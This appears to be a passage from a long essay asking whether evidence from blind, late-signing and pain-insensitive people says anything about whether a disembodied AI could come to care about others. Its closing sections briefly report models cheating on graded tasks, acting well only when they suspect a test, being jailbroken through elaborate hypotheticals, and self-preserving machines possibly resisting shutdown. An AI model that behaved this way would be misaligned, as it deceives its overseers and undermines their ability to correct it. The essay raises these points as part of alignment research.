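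An example with invented numbers shows how both cases could be true. Suppose a toddler gets 3 units of reward from seeing a parent, 3 from hearing them and 4 from touching them, but 5 from playing alone. A blind toddler still gets 7 units from being with a parent, and so prefers it. Now suppose a later stage of the reward circuitry multiplies the total from these three senses by 1 in most children but by 0.3 in a few. Those few get only 3 units from being with a parent, so they prefer to play alone even though all their senses work.

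In this example, the toddler would still prefer company after losing any one sense, but not if the multiplier were weak. Testing the senses one at a time would never reveal this dependence on the multiplier. Real reward circuitry could be similar, with many interchangeable inputs and a few later stages that have no substitute.

How strongly psychopathy counts against Pope depends on its cause, which is still unclear. Twin studies suggest that genes considerably influence callous traits in children, but those genes may act on attention, fear or learning rather than specifically on social reward. Harsh treatment in childhood may also contribute. If a slight difference in the reward circuitry could cause psychopathy, value formation would be quite sensitive to that detail. If it took a large difference, or many at once, Pope could reasonably say that most people develop concern for others despite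 a good deal of ordinary variation, and that psychopathy arises well outside that range.

### The version that survives

Blind people's values support a narrower conclusion than Pope's. Children can come to care about others without any innate reward that depends on sight, as long as they have other ways of sensing people, someone looks after them, and the rest of their reward circuitry works. This counts strongly against any theory in which human values require eye contact or the sight of a smile, and makes it less likely that every detail of the reward circuitry has to be exactly right.

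The blindness argument does not extend to losing several channels at once, to rewards that favour the wrong things, or to faults in a stage that all the channels share. Pope prefers childhood to evolution as a guide to AI mainly because of how similar he thinks childhood learning and AI learning are, so that preference does not depend on the blindness argument. But his critic's objection still largely holds, because blindness changes what reaches the reward circuitry far more than it changes the circuitry itself.

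## What the cases imply for an AI without a body

Everyone described so far lacked one or two channels but had the rest, along with a human brain. Nearly all of them also had people who fed them, held them and tried to communicate with them. A disembodied AI, meaning one with no body to protect and no bodily sensations, has none of this. The most familiar kind is the language model, which learns mainly from text. Many current models also accept pictures and sound, but unlike pain or hunger, these inputs carry no information about the model's own condition.

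A language model also learns differently from a child. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. They then reward it for answers and actions that they or automatic graders score highly. These rewards shape its behaviour somewhat as innate rewards shape a child's, but the developers choose them, and they need not involve comfort, pain or other people's company.

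A language model differs from a blind child in the channels it learns through, the kind of learner it is and how it was brought up. Pope's argument from blindness deals with the loss of one channel, so we cannot use it to predict whether a language model would care about anyone. The human cases are more useful for judging two narrower claims: that language can stand in for missing experience, and that nobody can care about others without having something to lose.

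### What people born blind know about colour and seeing

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds "yellow" but might suppose that yellow was a texture. Marina Bedny, who led the brain scans of blind adults listening to stories about beliefs, and her colleagues have spent years testing this view. In fact, blind children know early on that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect it. Blind adults know that staring is longer and more intense than peeking, and that orange is more like red than like blue.

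In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The two groups sorted the animals very similarly by shape (correlation 0.81) and texture (0.77), but much less so by colour (0.35).

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known the animals' colours best, because sighted people used the most consistent words for colour.

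Inference leaves gaps in knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

Bedny's team later asked about the colours of everyday objects. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to know that bananas are yellow, but understood equally well that two bananas will probably be the same colour, and why. Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, adds that they made similar inferences about objects that were new to them. Bedny thinks talking to people conveys how colour works better than it conveys arbitrary facts about which things are which colour.

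Blind people still lack some of the colour knowledge that sighted people have. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain research in which both groups had colour knowledge derived from language, but only sighted people had a second form derived from seeing. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who went blind early also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

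This gives reason to hope that a text-trained system could understand suffering without having suffered. But the blind participants learned language while handling objects and living among people, which may have helped them understand what they heard.

### Which human concepts language models recover from text

Testing a text-only model can show how much language conveys without any of that help. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Bright colours serve a purpose in half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, and are irrelevant or distracting in the rest, such as an instruction manual.

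Both groups and the model gave more colours to the first kind of object. On average, blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the typical sighted estimates, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated with each group's at about 0.50 on average, and a few of its answers, including one about scrapbooking tape, were far from anyone's.

A blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen a manual. People who can see wrote most of the text it learned from, so it writes what they would write. For the same reason, a model's statement that it feels sorry for someone is poor evidence that it feels anything.

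Larger comparisons use ratings of words. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others covered how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, or by moving a particular part of the body.

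For each kind of rating, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. GPT-4, the best of the four models, reached that level for all seven general qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. The other three did not reach it for any sense or movement. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on qualities related to vision.

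These models are now old, and the gap is partly a matter of training. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further on people's ratings of words, then compared how the model and people grouped words by the sensations and movements involved. The match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. Training on similar information in a question-and-answer format helped much less.

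The model became better at predicting what people say about their sensations, without acquiring any of its own. This kind of test can measure only how well it predicts.

Emotion matters more than smell or movement for the question of values, but the results on emotion seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues found that models did well at rating how exciting words are. But in *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found that models neglect emotion when not asked about it. They asked 21 models for the first four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention awe or a favourite concert. Compared with people, the models gave more words that merely go with the noun, and fewer emotions and inner states.

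The researchers compared the kinds of things each model mentioned for each noun with the kinds people mentioned. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better, and neither different instructions nor training on images closed the gap. But when the researchers asked the models to rate nouns directly on such qualities, the best model came within about 0.1 of the agreement between people.

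Chlapanis and colleagues also found features in two open models that tracked some of these qualities. Strengthening the features made the models mention the corresponding kinds of things more often. Listing associations is very different from moral behaviour, but it is a measurable case in which models contain information about feelings and seldom use it as people do unless something prompts them to.

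### Millidge's view: values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge thinks empathy can arise without a special brain circuit. He has also argued that human values are mostly concepts people learn through language. In this account, the brain learns to predict what it hears and sees, much as a language model learns to predict text. People talk constantly about fairness, loyalty and cruelty, so a child forms clear concepts of them. Words such as "good" and "wrong" carry approval or disapproval, which spreads to whatever is mentioned alongside them. Praise and blame then connect the concepts to the child's rewards.

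Innate rewards play a smaller part. Millidge argues that they dominate when someone is hungry or cold, but give little guidance on what to do next once basic needs are met. People then rely on what they think they *should* do, which they learn mostly from their culture.

If this is right, a system trained on human writing should form much the same concepts of value, even without a body. Millidge considers this the easiest part of alignment and thought that GPT-4 already had a sophisticated knowledge of human values. The next step, using rewards to make the system pursue those concepts, is the most uncertain. The concepts then have to remain reliable despite attempts to exploit their weak points, including by the system itself as it searches for actions that score well.

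Byrnes disagreed about innate rewards. He thinks a person who is warm and well fed still has strong innate drives, such as the drive for social status, and that impressing one's friends belongs in the same category as eating when hungry. On this view, culture determines what impresses people, but the desire to impress comes from an innate drive. Byrnes added that the disagreement partly reflects different expectations about AI. He would probably stop studying the brain's innate circuits if he believed that systems built on language models would lead to human-level AI.

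Deaf people who got access to language late are a good test of Millidge's view. If concern for others came mainly through language, they should have grown up noticeably less caring. Yet the Nicaraguan homesigners engaged readily with other people without any conventional language. Language seems to matter more for reasoning about beliefs, and probably for abstract values such as justice, than for wanting company or being fond of someone.

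Millidge later explained that "linguistic" meant abstract concepts in general, which words fit well. That makes the homesigners less of a problem, since they could have formed such concepts without words. But it weakens the case for optimism about AI, because the homesigners must have formed their concepts by living with other people, while a language model has only words to learn from.

### The view that caring requires something at stake

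Other researchers think that no amount of text will make a system care, because nothing that happens matters to it. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals AI systems pursue. A living thing has one goal of its own, to stay alive. To do so, it must keep its temperature, chemistry and energy within safe limits, a process called homeostasis.

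Man and Damasio propose building machines with the same problem. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a machine would have to sense threats to its own existence and would need something like feelings to guide it away from them. They also suggest that machines vulnerable in this way might come to respond with empathy, according to the summary in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025).

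Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, went further and argued that only an AI that is itself vulnerable and fully empathic would be safe. They say work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and displaying suitable responses, and has left out feeling anything. They think this approach encourages "sociopathic behaviors".

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to explain why a machine that looks after itself would also look after others.

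1. A mortal machine in an unpredictable world cannot foresee every danger, so its best policy is to keep as many options open as possible.
2. Over a long period, its options depend partly on others, who can share information and resources or come to its rescue.
3. Keeping those others safe and capable therefore protects its own future.
4. It also cannot control itself perfectly, so the boundary between itself and the world is a matter of degree. Partners who reliably coordinate with it can come to count as part of the self that it protects.

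The third step gives the machine a reason to help useful partners but not a dying stranger. The fourth is supposed to go further, but it too favours those who are reliable and nearby. A system that protects its own existence and tries to keep its options open may also resist being switched off, which is one of the outcomes alignment researchers most want to avoid. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such agents may compete, but expect cooperation to serve them better in the long run.

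The Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada has made a related proposal to give robots an artificial nervous system for pain. A robot would first experience pain from its own mishaps and later share the pain it observes in others. Empathy, and eventually morality, would develop from there. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) treats Asada's work as a foundation for robots that develop empathy through experience, as children do, instead of having it programmed in.

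### An experiment with simulated agents

Man has since helped to test part of this idea. In Yoshida and Man (2025), *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, two simulated agents each need food to keep up their energy. In the simplest version, one agent holds all the food, and at every step it can either eat or pass food to its partner. It learns by trial and error to reduce a quantity called its drive, which measures how far it is from a healthy state. In some runs the researchers made the partner's condition part of that drive:

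drive = own need + w × partner's need

They set w at 0.5. In this version, need is about 3.0 for a hungry agent and 0.05 for a fed one. Suppose the agent with the food is fed and its partner is hungry. If the agent passes the food, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by about 0.3. It gains nothing in return if w is 0, but when w is 0.5, feeding the partner lowers the agent's own drive by about 1.5, so sharing is well worth it.

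Agents without the link rarely shared food, even when they could observe that their partner was hungry, because knowing this gave them no reason to act. Agents with only the link shared often, and those that could also observe their partner's hunger shared mainly when their partner needed food.

Much of this result follows from the formula, since a positive w makes the agent value its partner's welfare. In a more elaborate and informative version, both agents could move around and find food, but either might have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it. Each was therefore vulnerable and might need the other's help, as in Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument. Even so, helping emerged only when the researchers linked the agents' drives.

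This counts against the idea that vulnerability produces care by itself, though not decisively, because the agents were very simple and Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind machines that understand one another well and plan far ahead. It also raises the question of whether the body contributes anything. The term w produced the helping, and a designer could in principle reward an agent for other people's welfare without giving it any needs of its own.

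A body might still help an agent find out what others need. In further runs, Yoshida and Man hid the partner's energy level and let the agent see only an outward "expression" of it. The agent learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then read its partner's expressions the same way. This worked because both agents produced expressions by the same fixed rule. A language model has no such similarity to a person, so it would have to learn what people's expressions mean from what people have written about them.

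### What people who feel no pain imply

The patients in Danziger's studies had never felt pain, but they scored about as high as other people on an empathy questionnaire. This is evidence against the strongest version of Asada's proposal. In people, at least, empathy does not have to begin with pain. Pain could still be a useful starting point for a robot, which would have no grief, loneliness or fear to draw on instead.

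People who feel no pain are much weaker evidence against Man and Damasio, because they can still be injured and lack only the warning. If concern for others depended on how carefully people guard their own bodies, someone like Paul, who jumped off a roof to get into hospital, should have had very little of it. But he still had plenty at stake, since he could be bereaved and he wanted other people's attention.

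The patients also complicate Christov-Moore and colleagues' warning about empathy without feeling. Some of them seem to have worked out other people's pain by deliberately imagining it, so thinking can partly replace shared pain. But people need a reason to make that effort. The patients presumably had one from a lifetime of other feelings and relationships, and we cannot tell from their case where an AI would get one.

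The cases are mildly encouraging for Millidge's view, because the patients judged painful events well from words alone. A language model has access to far more descriptions of accidents than any patient has heard, so it might estimate the pain of a twisted ankle very accurately. That accuracy would not show whether it would help the injured person.

### Stating a norm and acting on it

Today's leading models can explain why cheating is wrong, but they differ widely in how often they cheat on the tasks people give them, according to the security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026).

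Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since all these models learn what people think of cheating from much the same kinds of text. A single model's behavior can also vary. Millidge pointed out that users could sometimes get ChatGPT to stop following its rules by putting a request inside an elaborate hypothetical, which presumably did not change what it knew about those rules.

None of these models has a body, so the lack of one cannot explain why some cheat more than others. At most, it might explain why any of them cheat, and people with bodies cheat too. Supporters of embodied AI could still take the cheating as confirmation that the models know the norm, as a person with psychopathy may, but have no motive to follow it because nothing is at stake for them.

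Training is a more obvious explanation for the differences. An automatic grader that checks only whether a program passes its tests will also reward a model that passes them by cheating. Companies probably also differ in how much they do to discourage cheating.

Ability may matter too, since a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat. A model might also behave well in a test only because it suspects it is being tested.

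Cheating is also an imperfect measure of caring, because many such tasks have no victim and a model could follow every rule without any concern for the people the rules protect. In a better test of the embodied view, researchers would train two copies of the same model identically, except that one would also have to keep something like an energy supply within safe limits. They would then compare how much of its own reward each copy gave up to spare someone harm when it had no reason to think it was being tested. A third copy would have no needs of its own but would be rewarded directly for other people's welfare. If it helped as much as the copy with needs, the body would not explain the difference.
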